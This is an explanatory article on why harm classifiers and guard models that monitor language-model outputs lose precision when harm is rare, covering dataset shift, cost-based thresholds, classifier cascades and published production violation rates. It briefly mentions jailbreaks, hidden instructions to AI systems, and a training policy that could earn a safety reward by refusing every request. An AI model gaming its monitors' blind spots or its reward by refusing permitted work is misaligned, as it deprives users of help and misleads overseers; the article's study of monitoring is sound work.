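# Base rates, distribution shift and the precision of harm classifiers on model outputs

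## Harm classifiers, their error rates and the data they are tested on

A harm classifier is a model that scores a text for harmfulness and flags it when the score passes a threshold. Companies run harm classifiers alongside their chatbots, and researchers use them to grade how safe a language model is. Some are small networks built only for this task. Others are language models, either fine-tuned for moderation (guard models) or general-purpose and instructed to act as a safety judge. All of them sometimes flag harmless texts and miss harmful ones. A classifier's precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Precision depends on both the classifier and the texts it scores, so a figure measured on one collection of texts may be badly wrong for another.

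### Inputs, outputs and uses

A harm classifier can take in the user's prompt, the model's response, or both. *Exstill* (2026), a report on a processor for language models that also compares guard models, makes the usual distinction between prompt classification, which concerns the user's message, and response classification, which concerns the assistant's reply given its prompt. The prompt matters even when only the reply is being classified, since "yes, in equal parts" may be a cooking tip or a step in making a poison. Some guard models also detect refusals, which is a separate task. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). A correct answer and a needless refusal are both harmless, so a harm label does not distinguish between them.

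A harm classifier usually flags a text by comparing a score with a threshold. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a classifier that gives each prompt a harm probability between 0 and 1 and blocks the prompt if that probability reaches the threshold, which is 0.25 by default. Lowering the threshold to 0.03 blocks more prompts but may raise more false alarms, while raising it to 0.50 reduces false alarms but may let more harm through. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) studies a commercial language-model judge that is given one fixed question, whether the response meaningfully helps cause harm to people, property or society, and returns the probability that the answer is yes. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a guard model that instead labels each text safe, controversial or unsafe. An operator can count controversial texts as harmful (strict mode) or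 harmless (loose mode), which amounts to choosing between two thresholds.

People put these flags and scores to four uses:

- Blocking: the operator withholds a flagged prompt or response. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a guard for responses that works behind a second guard for prompts.
- Monitoring: the text goes through, and the flag goes to a log or a human reviewer.
- Measuring a model's harm rate: researchers send the model a fixed list of harmful requests and report what share of its responses the classifier flags. HarmBench, a public benchmark, comes with its own classifier for this purpose.
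- Training: the score becomes part of the number that a training algorithm tries to increase.

Depending on how the classifier is used, a false alarm annoys a user, wastes a reviewer's time, inflates a published harm rate, or pushes a model in training away from harmless outputs.

### Counting the errors

Suppose human readers have labelled 400 texts harmful and 600 harmless, and a classifier then scores all 1,000 at a fixed threshold. Each text falls into one of four cells.

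| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 360 | 90 | 450 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 510 | 550 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all texts that are harmful, here 400 of 1,000, or 40%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, 360 of 450 (top row), or 80%. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags, 360 of 400 (first column), or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags, 90 of 600, or 15%.

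The classifier wrongly flagged 90 harmless texts. These are 15% of all the harmless texts, which is the false positive rate, and 20% of all the flags, which is the share of flags that are wrong. The two measures are easy to confuse, and the gap between them is small here only because harm is common in this set.

F1 condenses precision and recall into one figure, their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.9}{0.8 + 0.9} \approx 0.85$$

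F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which lies closer to the lower of the two, so flagging every text gives a high F1 only if most of the texts are harmful. The formula does not use the 510 harmless texts that the classifier correctly left unflagged.

Much of the literature uses the medical names: sensitivity or true positive rate for recall, positive predictive value for precision, and specificity for one minus the false positive rate. Recall and the false positive rate are each calculated from one column of the table, while precision and F1 combine both columns. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, show the effect of changing the class balance with 20 items. Going from ten positives and ten negatives to five positives and fifteen negatives leaves recall at 0.6 and the false positive rate at 0.4, but lowers precision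 from 0.6 to 0.33.

All these figures are measured at a single threshold. Papers often also report ROC-AUC, which covers every threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold changes, and it equals the probability that the classifier scores a random harmful text above a random harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1.0, whatever the base rate.

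### Curated datasets and real traffic

If one text in a thousand were harmful, a team would have to read about 400,000 texts drawn at random from a chatbot's logs to find 400 harmful ones, the number in the example. Developers therefore select or write their texts, which produces a curated dataset.

Rao and colleagues describe how they built their training data. They used a language model to generate harmful prompts across 13 kinds of risk, then had GPT-4 write harmless counterparts, some of which look unsafe on the surface and some of which raise sensitive topics in a safe way. Another tool rewrote both harmful and harmless prompts as jailbreaks, which disguise a request to get past a model's safeguards. For each prompt, they collected replies that complied and replies that refused by adding an instruction to comply or refuse. This part of the training data had 10,551 harmful prompts and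 7,270 harmless ones, so about 59% were harmful. They also took prompts from logs of real conversations, but included 944 harmful and 944 harmless ones for balance, so even this part is not a representative sample of real traffic.

For the test set, three annotators labelled each of 1,725 prompt-response pairs, and the majority vote set the final label. Their agreement on whether a response was harmful was 0.50 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The "truly harmful" column of a table like the one above therefore records majority opinion, and the annotators disagreed on a fair number of the pairs.

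Harmful responses are harder to obtain than harmful prompts because models with safety training rarely write them. The Qwen Team therefore took unsafe responses from base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants. As a result, many of the harmful examples come from a different kind of model than the one the classifier will monitor.

Real traffic means texts sampled from actual use without selecting for harm. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) describes a curated set and a set of real traffic for the same Polish classifier. The curated set holds 6,885 texts, filtered beforehand for dangerous categories and deliberately kept at about 55% safe and 45% harmful. The real traffic set holds 3,000 random, unfiltered user prompts, of which the smaller version of the classifier flagged just under 3%.

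Harm classifiers are still usually tested on curated sets. *HaloGuard 2.0* compares guard models by their average F1 on six English benchmarks of response harm, and *Exstill* also averages F1 over groups of benchmarks. Curated sets are useful because they are public, so different teams can test on the same items, and because they contain enough harmful items to measure recall. But F1 combines counts from both columns of the table, and the makers of a curated set choose the size of each column.

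### Three ways in which two datasets can differ

A labelled dataset can be thought of as a series of draws from a joint distribution, which gives the probability of meeting a particular text together with a particular label. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift as any change in that distribution. To say what kind of change it is, it helps to split the distribution in two, as González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, do:

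$$p(\text{text}, \text{label}) = p(\text{label}) \times p(\text{text} \mid \text{label})$$

The first factor is the base rate. The second is the mix of texts within the harmful class and within the harmless class.

A base-rate shift changes p(label) but not p(text | label). Harm becomes rarer or more common, while a typical harmful text looks the same as before. The statistical literature calls this prior probability shift, label shift or prevalence shift, among other names, and *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) treats these three as interchangeable. A pure base-rate shift does not change recall or the false positive rate. Recall is the sum of p(text | harmful) over all the texts that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the same sum for p(text | harmless), so neither depends on p(label). One can produce such a shift on purpose by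 deleting texts at random from one class. González and colleagues caution that outside the laboratory, the condition that p(text | label) stays the same is hard to meet or verify.

A harm classifier's score is accurate as a probability only for a particular base rate of harm. If 70% of the texts that score 0.7 are harmful in one dataset, a smaller share will be harmful in a dataset where harm is rarer, because harmless texts make up more of the texts with that score.

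A within-class shift changes the second factor. Suppose the 400 harmful texts in the table consist of 300 blunt ones, of which the classifier catches 95%, and 100 veiled ones, of which it catches 75%. It then catches 285 blunt texts and 75 veiled ones, which add up to the 360 in the top left cell. If the proportions were reversed, it would catch 95 plus 225, or 320, and recall would fall from 90% to 80% even though the base rate was still 40% and the classifier had not changed. The harmless class can shift in the same way and alter the false positive rate. Zhang and Ren (2025), in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, describe classifiers that were trained on human posts from sources such as social media and then applied to text from language models, where false alarms rose so much that the classifiers became almost unusable.

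Two datasets can also differ in what counts as harm. Here the texts may be identical and the labels still disagree. Relabelling moves texts from one column of the table to the other, so it disturbs both factors at once, and the opposite split, p(text) × p(label | text), shows it more clearly: the first part stays as it was and the second changes. The usual name is concept shift. The survey of medical imaging gives the example of a pattern in chest X-rays that doctors might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and might label COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. (Its formal definition also covers some changes in p(text | label), which are within-class shifts, so it is worth checking which sense a given paper has in mind.)

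Makers of harm datasets follow different rules for what counts as harmful. The Qwen Team tested the largest version of their guard model on the prompts of two public benchmarks, Aegis and OpenAI Moderation. On Aegis, it reached an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI Moderation, it reached 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. The team's report attributes this reversal to the stricter definition of harm in Aegis. The size of the differences suggests that F1 partly measures how well the definition of harm a classifier applies matches the one used to label the test.

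The three kinds of difference usually occur together. The two Polish datasets differ in base rate, make-up and labelling rules. Their make-up differs because only one was filtered for dangerous content. In the curated set, a text belongs to a harm category if at least 60% of its volunteer annotators put it there. For the random prompts, two annotators judged each flagged text and a third settled disagreements.

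### Policy and reward

When a harm classifier serves in training, two terms from reinforcement learning come in. In reinforcement learning a model produces outputs, each output gets a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that outputs with high numbers become more likely. The policy is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. Given the same risky question a hundred times, a policy might refuse seventy times and answer in various ways the other thirty. The reward is the number. (Papers on guard models also use "policy" for the written rules about what is unsafe, which is a different thing altogether.)

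Lee and colleagues use a typical set-up. At each step, the policy generates eight responses to each of 32 prompts. For a harmful prompt, the reward is one minus the judge's harm probability, so a response with a harm probability of 0.1 gets a reward of 0.9. The algorithm then raises the probability of responses that score higher than the others to the same prompt and lowers the probability of the rest. In another version, the reward is 1 if the harm probability is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so it depends only on whether the judge flags the response.

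The Qwen Team tried a reward of 1 when their guard model labelled both the policy's reasoning and its final answer safe, and 0 otherwise. A policy can get this reward by refusing every request, so they also designed a second reward that includes a helpfulness score and a penalty for refusals.

A training run like those Lee and colleagues describe lasts 300 steps and produces 76,800 responses. Each step changes the policy, so the next batch of responses comes from a slightly different distribution, but the judge scores every batch the same way.

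## How a low base rate lowers precision

The classifier in the table of 1,000 texts had a precision of 80% when 40% of the texts were harmful. If only one text in a thousand were harmful, the same recall of 90% and false positive rate of 15% would give a precision of 0.6%, or more than 160 false alarms for every correct flag.

### The formula

Let π be the base rate, R the recall and F the false positive rate. A text drawn at random is harmful with probability π, and the classifier then flags it with probability R, so a share πR of all texts is both harmful and flagged. In the same way, a share (1−π)F is harmless and flagged. Adding the two gives the flag rate, the share of all texts that the classifier flags. Precision is the harmful part of the flag rate:

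$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

This is Bayes' theorem, and it is easier to use in terms of odds. Odds of 1 to 4 that a flag is right mean one correct flag for every four false alarms. Dividing the correct flags by the false alarms gives

$$\text{odds that a flag is right} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{R}{F}$$

The first factor is the base-rate odds. The second, which medical statisticians call the positive likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely the classifier is to flag a harmful text than a harmless one.

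A better classifier than the one above might have a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%, so that R/F is 45. On a million texts, it would produce the following results.

| Base rate | Harmful texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450,000 | 10,000 | 98% | 0.94 |
| 5% | 45,000 | 19,000 | 70% | 0.79 |
| 1% | 9,000 | 19,800 | 31% | 0.46 |
| 0.1% | 900 | 19,980 | 4.3% | 0.08 |
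| 0.01% | 90 | 19,998 | 0.45% | 0.01 |

As the base rate falls below 5%, the number of false alarms hardly changes, because nearly all the texts are already harmless, but the number of correct flags falls in proportion to the base rate. Once harm is rare, a tenfold drop in the base rate therefore reduces precision almost tenfold.

One can also solve for the false positive rate that a wanted precision p requires:

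$$F = R \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{1-p}{p}$$

At a base rate of 0.1%, the classifier would need a false positive rate of about 0.09% to reach 50% precision, which is about 22 times lower than its actual rate of 2%. To reach 90% precision, it would need a rate of 0.01%. Even perfect recall would only raise precision from 4.3% to 4.8%, whereas halving the false positive rate would raise it to 8.3%.

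A false positive rate of 0.09% is also hard to confirm on a test set of ordinary size. A classifier with that rate would flag about one of 1,000 harmless items on average, and a classifier with twice the rate would often do just as well by luck.

### Measures that move with the base rate and measures that do not

A pure base-rate shift changes neither R nor F, so it does not change ROC-AUC. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) demonstrated this in *Performance metrics in machine learning* with made-up scores for 100 positive and 100 negative cases. They repeated each negative score 99 times, which lowered the base rate to 1% without changing the distribution of scores in either class. ROC-AUC stayed at 0.866, but average precision, which averages precision over the range of recall, fell from 0.884 to 0.354.

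In another of their scenarios, recall stays at 80% and the false positive rate at 10% while the base rate goes from 50% to 0.1%. F1 falls from 0.842 to 0.016. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, rises from 0.85 to 0.90 over the same range. (Accuracy is a poor guide when harm is rare anyway: at a base rate of 1%, a rule that never flags anything is 99% accurate.)

Because the formula includes the base rate, precision measured at one base rate can be corrected for another. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, trained a simple classifier, measured its precision at each level of recall on a balanced test set, and used the formula to predict the curve for a set with ten negatives to every positive. The prediction agreed well with the measured curve. Williams remarks that this method does not seem to be well known. It matters because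 researchers often build test sets for rare classes by keeping every rare example and discarding most of the common ones. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) warns that precision computed directly on such a set is too optimistic, and advises adjusting it to the real class ratio or using the ROC curve.

Researchers disagree about whether the ROC curve is the right tool for imbalanced data. Saito and Rehmsmeier prefer precision-recall plots, while *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* defends the ROC curve. In its example, a single point on the curve corresponds to a precision of 0.87 with one positive to nine negatives and 0.39 with one to 99. The paper argues that the curve is not misleading, because it is meant to describe the classifier apart from any particular mixture. That seems right,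 but an operator still has to know the precision on the mixture at hand, and ROC-AUC gives almost no information about it. False positive rates below 0.1% take up a thousandth of the horizontal axis, so they contribute at most 0.001 to the area, yet a usable threshold has to lie in that range when harm is rare.

*HALLMARK* (2026) reports that the ranking of tools that check bibliographies for false references stays the same at every base rate, even though their precision changes. With 2% of entries false, a checker built on the language model GPT-5.1 had a precision of 4.0%, so about 24 of every 25 flagged entries were false alarms. The odds form shows why the order holds for a ranking by precision, which depends only on R/F. A ranking by F1, the usual measure for guard models, can change with the base rate. For example, a more cautious classifier than the one in the table, with a recall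 of 60% and a false positive rate of 0.5%, has a lower F1 on a half-harmful benchmark (0.75 against 0.94) but a higher F1 at a base rate of 1% (0.57 against 0.46).

### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before language model developers did. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson applied Bayes' theorem to programs that search a computer system's logs for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is the habit of ignoring the base rate when judging what a positive result means. His introductory example is a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of having it.

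Axelsson's example for intrusion detection is a small installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. The base rate is therefore 2 in 100,000 records. If a detector caught every intrusion and had a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, 66% of its alarms would be real. With a recall of 70% and the same false positive rate, 58% would be real. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, at most about 2% would be real. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits such a system far more than the ability to recognise attacks, and that the number of false alarms should be judged against the expected number of intrusions.

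He wanted at least half the alarms to be real. No one had run experiments on this with security staff, so he relied on studies of operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most people would stop trusting a device by the time half its alarms were false. Several of the detectors he reviewed had false positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high to meet this target, and a few came close to it. He suspected that one of the tests overstated how well its detectors performed, because the attacks varied between training and testing but the harmless background traffic did not.

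The base rate in a calculation like this depends on the unit counted. Suppose that every conversation with a chatbot has twenty messages, and that 1% of conversations contain one harmful message while the rest contain none. The base rate is then 1% per conversation and 0.05% per message. The classifier's error rates have to be measured on the same unit as the base rate.

### Recomputing a published precision

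*Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) evaluates a detector that scores whole conversations for attempts to subvert a language model. The test set held 588 attacks and 10,066 harmless conversations, a base rate of 5.5%. The detector caught 534 of the attacks and raised 121 false alarms, so its precision was 534 out of 655, or 81.5%.

The same counts give a recall of 90.8% and a false positive rate of 1.2%, so R/F is about 75.5. If 1% of conversations are attacks, the odds that a flag is right are 75.5 to 99, a precision of 43%. At 0.1%, the odds are 75.5 to 999 and precision is 7%. The 81.5% precision applies to a set in which one conversation in 18 is an attack. An operator who expects a different share can redo the calculation, but the result will be inaccurate if the detector's recall or false positive rate is different on the operator's own traffic, as it often is.

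How often harm occurs in practice has to be measured, and OpenAI, among others, has published figures. Two ways of handling a low base rate follow from the formula.

### Setting the threshold by the cost of errors

A precision of 7% may be perfectly acceptable, depending on what follows a flag. Suppose that a text with a given score has probability q of being harmful. A false alarm costs $c_{FA}$, a missed harmful text costs $c_{M}$, and correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the text then costs $(1-q)\,c_{FA}$ on average, and letting it pass costs $q\,c_{M}$. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

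$$q \geq \frac{c_{FA}}{c_{FA} + c_{M}}$$

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should flag every text with at least a 1 in 21 chance (about 4.8%) of being harmful. Flagging texts near that threshold is right even though most of them are harmless. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general rule that allows penalties for correct decisions too. Elkan's example is that refusing a large credit card payment can be rational even when the payment is most likely legitimate.

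A similar comparison applies to a classifier as a whole. Compared with flagging nothing, each correct flag prevents a miss, but the classifier also raises false alarms. Using it is worthwhile as long as the number of false alarms per correct flag is smaller than $c_{M}/c_{FA}$. At a base rate of 0.1%, the classifier in the table raises about 22 false alarms for each correct flag, so its precision of 4.3% is acceptable if a miss is more than 22 times as bad as a false alarm. That could easily be true when a flag only sends the text to a further automatic check and the harm is help with a weapon, but it is much less likely when the flag blocks a user's answer and the harm is a rude remark.

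The threshold in the rule applies to the true probability q, which itself depends on the base rate. Elkan shows how to convert a probability from one base rate to another when nothing else changes. In odds, the conversion is

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{new base-rate odds}}{\text{old base-rate odds}}$$

Suppose a classifier's scores are accurate probabilities on a dataset where half the texts are harmful. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the right threshold for flagging a text on that dataset is 0.048. On traffic where one text in a thousand is harmful, the right threshold is 0.98, because a text must score that high before its real chance of being harmful reaches 4.8%. An operator who kept the 0.048 threshold would flag far too many texts.

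Many classifiers do not produce accurate probabilities at any base rate. The practical way to choose a threshold for them is to try several on labelled data and add up the costs of the errors. Baygin and colleagues did this for simulated data with 10% positives and misses 20 times as costly as false alarms. The threshold with the best F1 had a precision of 70% and cost 473.5 units per 1,000 cases, the most of the five thresholds they compared. The threshold chosen to minimise cost had a precision of 43.5% and cost 279.5 units. Choosing a threshold by F1 can therefore set a trade-off between misses and false alarms that nobody intended.

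The rule assumes that each false alarm does the same harm however many there are, which isn't true when humans review the alarms. Axelsson worried that a stream of false alarms would lead the security officer to ignore the real ones, in which case low precision would lower recall as well. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is costly because so many are false, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

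Raising a classifier's threshold to reduce false alarms can also greatly reduce its recall. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned safety classifier caught 40.0% of harmful texts when its false positive rate was held to 1%. When the model reasoned before answering, its overall accuracy improved, but it caught only 13.8% at the same false positive rate. At a base rate of 0.1%, precision would also be low, at about 3.8% without reasoning and 1.4% with it.

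### Cascades

In a cascade, a classifier that takes little compute screens all the traffic and passes the texts it flags to a second classifier, which usually takes more compute and makes the final decision. The screening raises the base rate for the second stage. If the classifier in the table does the screening at a base rate of 0.1%, it passes on 20,880 texts out of a million, and 4.3% of those are harmful. A second stage with the same recall of 90% and false positive rate of 2% on these texts would flag 810 of the 900 harmful ones and about 400 of the 19,980 harmless ones. Precision rises from 4.3% to 67%, but recall drops to 81% because a text has to be flagged twice.

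In the odds form, with a for the screening stage and b for the deciding stage, the ratios multiply:

$$\text{odds that a final flag is right} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{R_a}{F_a} \times \frac{R_b}{F_b}$$

This multiplication assumes that the two stages make their errors independently, both on harmful text and on harmless text. *Agentic Security* (2026), which derives the formula for automated security testing, stresses that real systems routinely violate this assumption. Two classifiers from the same model family tend to fail on the same inputs. As their errors overlap more, the second stage's effective ratio falls towards 1, the value at which the second stage adds nothing to the first.

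Even a small overlap between the two stages' mistakes can lower precision sharply. If the second stage repeats the first one's mistake on a tenth of the false alarms and judges the rest independently, it flags about 2,360 harmless texts instead of 400, and precision falls from 67% to 26%. If it repeats half of the mistakes, precision falls to 7%. Some overlap is to be expected, since the harmless texts that reach the second stage are the ones that resembled harmful texts enough for the first stage to flag them.

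A second stage can do better than a stricter threshold because it adds new information about the text. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) compares the two approaches for detecting hidden instructions to AI systems in legal contracts. One version used Anthropic's mid-tier model Claude Haiku 4.5 and kept only the flags the model was 95% confident in. The other sent all of Haiku's flags to the stronger Claude Opus 4.8.

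| | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku with a strict threshold | 84.4% | 0.53% |
| Haiku, then Opus | 90.0% | 0.00% |

The cascade cost only 0.02 cents more per document. Evidently, a second model from the same family as the first can still bring a large gain if it is much more capable. The 0.00% false alarm rate means only that no false alarms turned up in a finite test. Where harm is rare, even a rate of a few hundredths of a percent would matter.

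*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces cascades in machine learning to work by Viola and Jones in 2001. The paper's cascade for Google's Gemini models first scores each text with a classifier that uses little compute, then sends the text to a language model only if the score falls between two thresholds. Moving the thresholds further apart sends more texts to the language model, which uses more compute.

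### Anthropic's cascade and its refusal rate

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a cascade that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first stage is a linear probe, a very small classifier that uses the internal activations Claude computes anyway while writing. It scores every exchange (the user's prompt and the response). Exchanges that score above a threshold go to a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is a weighted combination of the two, with 55% of the weight on the probe.

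Under the cost rule, the first stage can have a low threshold for flagging. Anthropic explains in its summary that a flag at that stage leads to a closer check rather than a refusal, so a false alarm uses only a little computation and the user never notices. A miss is more serious because the exchange never reaches the second stage. In an earlier version of the cascade, the team set the first threshold to catch the vast majority of known attacks, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage.

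Cunningham and colleagues report a trial of the final version on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so roughly one in 110 of the exchanges that reached the second stage ended in a refusal. Even if the probe passed on every harmful exchange, the base rate at the second stage would be at most about 18 times higher than in the full traffic. If one exchange in 10,000 were truly harmful, at most about 0.2% of those at the second stage would be, so the final decision also has to keep false alarms very rare.

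The paper defines the 0.05% as "the proportion of queries refused", so it doesn't measure how many refusals were correct. Precision is the share of queries that are both harmful and refused, divided by this 0.05%, but the first number is unknown. If one query in 10,000 were harmful and the system refused them all, a fifth of its refusals would be correct. If one in 100,000 were harmful, at most 2% would be. At one in 2,000, precision could be anything up to 100%.

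The refusal rate limits how high the false positive rate can be, because there cannot be more false alarms than refusals. The system therefore refused at most about 0.05% of harmless queries, which is low enough for many purposes whatever the precision. Anthropic's summary calls the figure a refusal rate "on harmless queries". Taken literally, that is the false positive rate, which would match the paper's definition only if practically every refusal was a mistake.

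Multiplying the two stages' R/F ratios would not give the precision either, because the final score reuses the probe's score and so the stages are not independent. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the Haiku-based classifier had less correlated scores than two separate fine-tuned classifiers did, which is a good reason to combine them. But they measured this on attempted jailbreaks, and the false alarms come from ordinary users. To turn the 0.05% into a precision, someone would have to read a sample of the refused queries and count how many were harmful.

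## Measured harm rates and classifier precision on real traffic

OpenAI has published estimates of how often ChatGPT users show signs of distress and how often its models write something that breaks OpenAI's rules. Nearly all of these rates are far below 1%, where a classifier's precision depends mostly on its false positive rate. A Polish comparison of seven classifiers measured precision on unfiltered prompts. A second Polish study tested some of the same classifiers on curated sets and got very different results.

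### Signs of distress in ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives three estimates for ChatGPT traffic in October 2025.

| Sign | Share of messages | Share of users active in a given week |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 0.07% |
| Suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% | 0.15% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.03% | 0.15% |

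The user figure for suicide covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs, so the two are not quite comparable. Some messages fall under more than one heading, so adding the rows would count them more than once.

All three estimates concern what a conversation reveals about the user. A user's message that expresses suicidal thoughts is not a harmful output, and ChatGPT may answer it well. The figures are therefore base rates for a classifier that detects distress in conversations, and they provide little information about how often the model responds badly.

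Measured harm rates on real traffic are low enough to hurt the precision of almost any classifier. At a base rate of 0.01%, a classifier with 90% recall must wrongly flag no more than about one in 11,000 harmless messages for half its flags to be correct.

OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote. It accepts some false positives in order to detect a useful share of the unsafe conversations. Like Axelsson, it compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. The post does not give the detection system's precision or recall.

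Without those two figures, it is hard to know how far to trust an estimate that comes from counting flags. Flag rate times precision and base rate times recall both give the share of texts that are harmful and flagged, so

$$\text{base rate} = \text{flag rate} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

A system with a precision of 20% and a recall of 80% flags four times as many messages as are harmful. A classifier's flag rate equals the base rate only if it produces as many false alarms as misses. OpenAI calls the published numbers its current best estimates and warns that they may change materially as its definitions and methods improve.

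### Harmful outputs in production

The most useful figures on harmful outputs come from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study of about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The researchers used GPT-5 Thinking to judge whether the last reply in each conversation broke OpenAI's rules in various categories. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and the sample excluded business accounts, traffic from other companies' software and conversations with attached files.

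The table shows their results for GPT-5.4 Thinking, along with the share of replies that broke the same rules on a deliberately hard test set.

| Category | Production | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.110% | 6.7% |
| Harassment | 0.063% | 21.0% |
| Hate | 0.039% | 5.7% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 0.016% | 2.9% |
| Violence | 0.014% | 16.9% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.012% | 3.4% |
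| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.011% | 0.0% |
| Extremism | 0.005% | 0.0% |
| Self-harm | 0.004% | 1.3% |

The researchers also tracked replies that encourage emotional reliance (0.032%) and replies that mishandle mental health problems (0.005%). The eleven rates add up to 0.31%, but some replies may fall into more than one category. The share of replies in at least one category is therefore between 0.11%, the rate for sexual content alone, and 0.31%.

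The hard prompts come from real conversations in which earlier models had answered badly. GPT-5.4 produced violations on them in seven categories, at rates between about 60 and 1,200 times those in production. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), which first published the scores on the hard prompts, warns that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic". The ranking of categories also differs. Violence is the second most common violation on the hard prompts but the fifth most common in production, and GPT-5.4 produced no violations for extremism or non-violent wrongdoing on the hard prompts, although both occur in production.

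There is only weak evidence that a hard test can show whether a new model is better or worse than the last one. Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which the production rate for a category changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The hard prompts predicted the direction of the change in seven of them. Three of the six failures were for extremism, where the hard prompts never drew a violation and so could not show a change. For their own method, the researchers took real conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user message, had the new model write the next reply and graded that reply. This predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 cases.

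The size of an improvement can also differ between an evaluation and production traffic. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an October 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model raised the share of acceptable replies in hard mental health conversations from 27% to 93%, cutting failures by about 90%. In production traffic, OpenAI estimated that the update reduced failures in challenging mental health conversations by 65%.

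Even the estimates based on real conversations were too low in ten of the eleven categories. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI used an earlier version of the replay method to estimate that 0.047% of the model's replies would count as harassment. Williams and colleagues later measured a rate of 0.063% in production. For extremism, the production rate was about five times the estimate. OpenAI had expected the estimates to be too high, because they ignored the other safeguards that act on ChatGPT's replies. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest forecasting errors to differences between their test environment and the production system.

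They also found that rates often varied more while one model was in use than between one model and the next, although changes to the model's standing instructions may account for some of this. An operator who measures a base rate may therefore find a different one a few weeks later.

### The graders' own errors

The production rates in the table are flag rates, because a language model supplied the labels. Williams and colleagues note that their graders may be imperfect, even though OpenAI had validated them. Very few mistakes can distort a measured rate as low as 0.004%. If a grader wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 27,000, it would produce the entire self-harm rate with no real cases.

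Graders do make such mistakes on model outputs. In the system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported a score of 0.868 for hate on the hard prompts, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4. Staff found that the low score came from requests to translate texts with disallowed content. OpenAI's rules permit translating such texts.

The mental health figures seem to have a similar problem, though it is less clear. The 0.005% of replies that mishandle mental health is about half the share of messages that show signs of psychosis or mania. If the two figures were accurate and comparable, GPT-5.4 would mishandle about half of these cases, yet 98.5% of its messages were acceptable in OpenAI's simulated mental health conversations. The estimates come from different models and different groups of users, and they may define the problem differently. Some of the flagged replies may also be false alarms.

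Human judgement does not settle every case either. OpenAI found that clinicians rating replies to conversations about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that humans agreed with a fact-checking grader on 75% of claims in replies to typical ChatGPT prompts. Staff who examined the disagreements concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the humans did. Precision can't be calculated from an agreement rate alone, because the rate doesn't show how many disagreements were false alarms and how many were misses.

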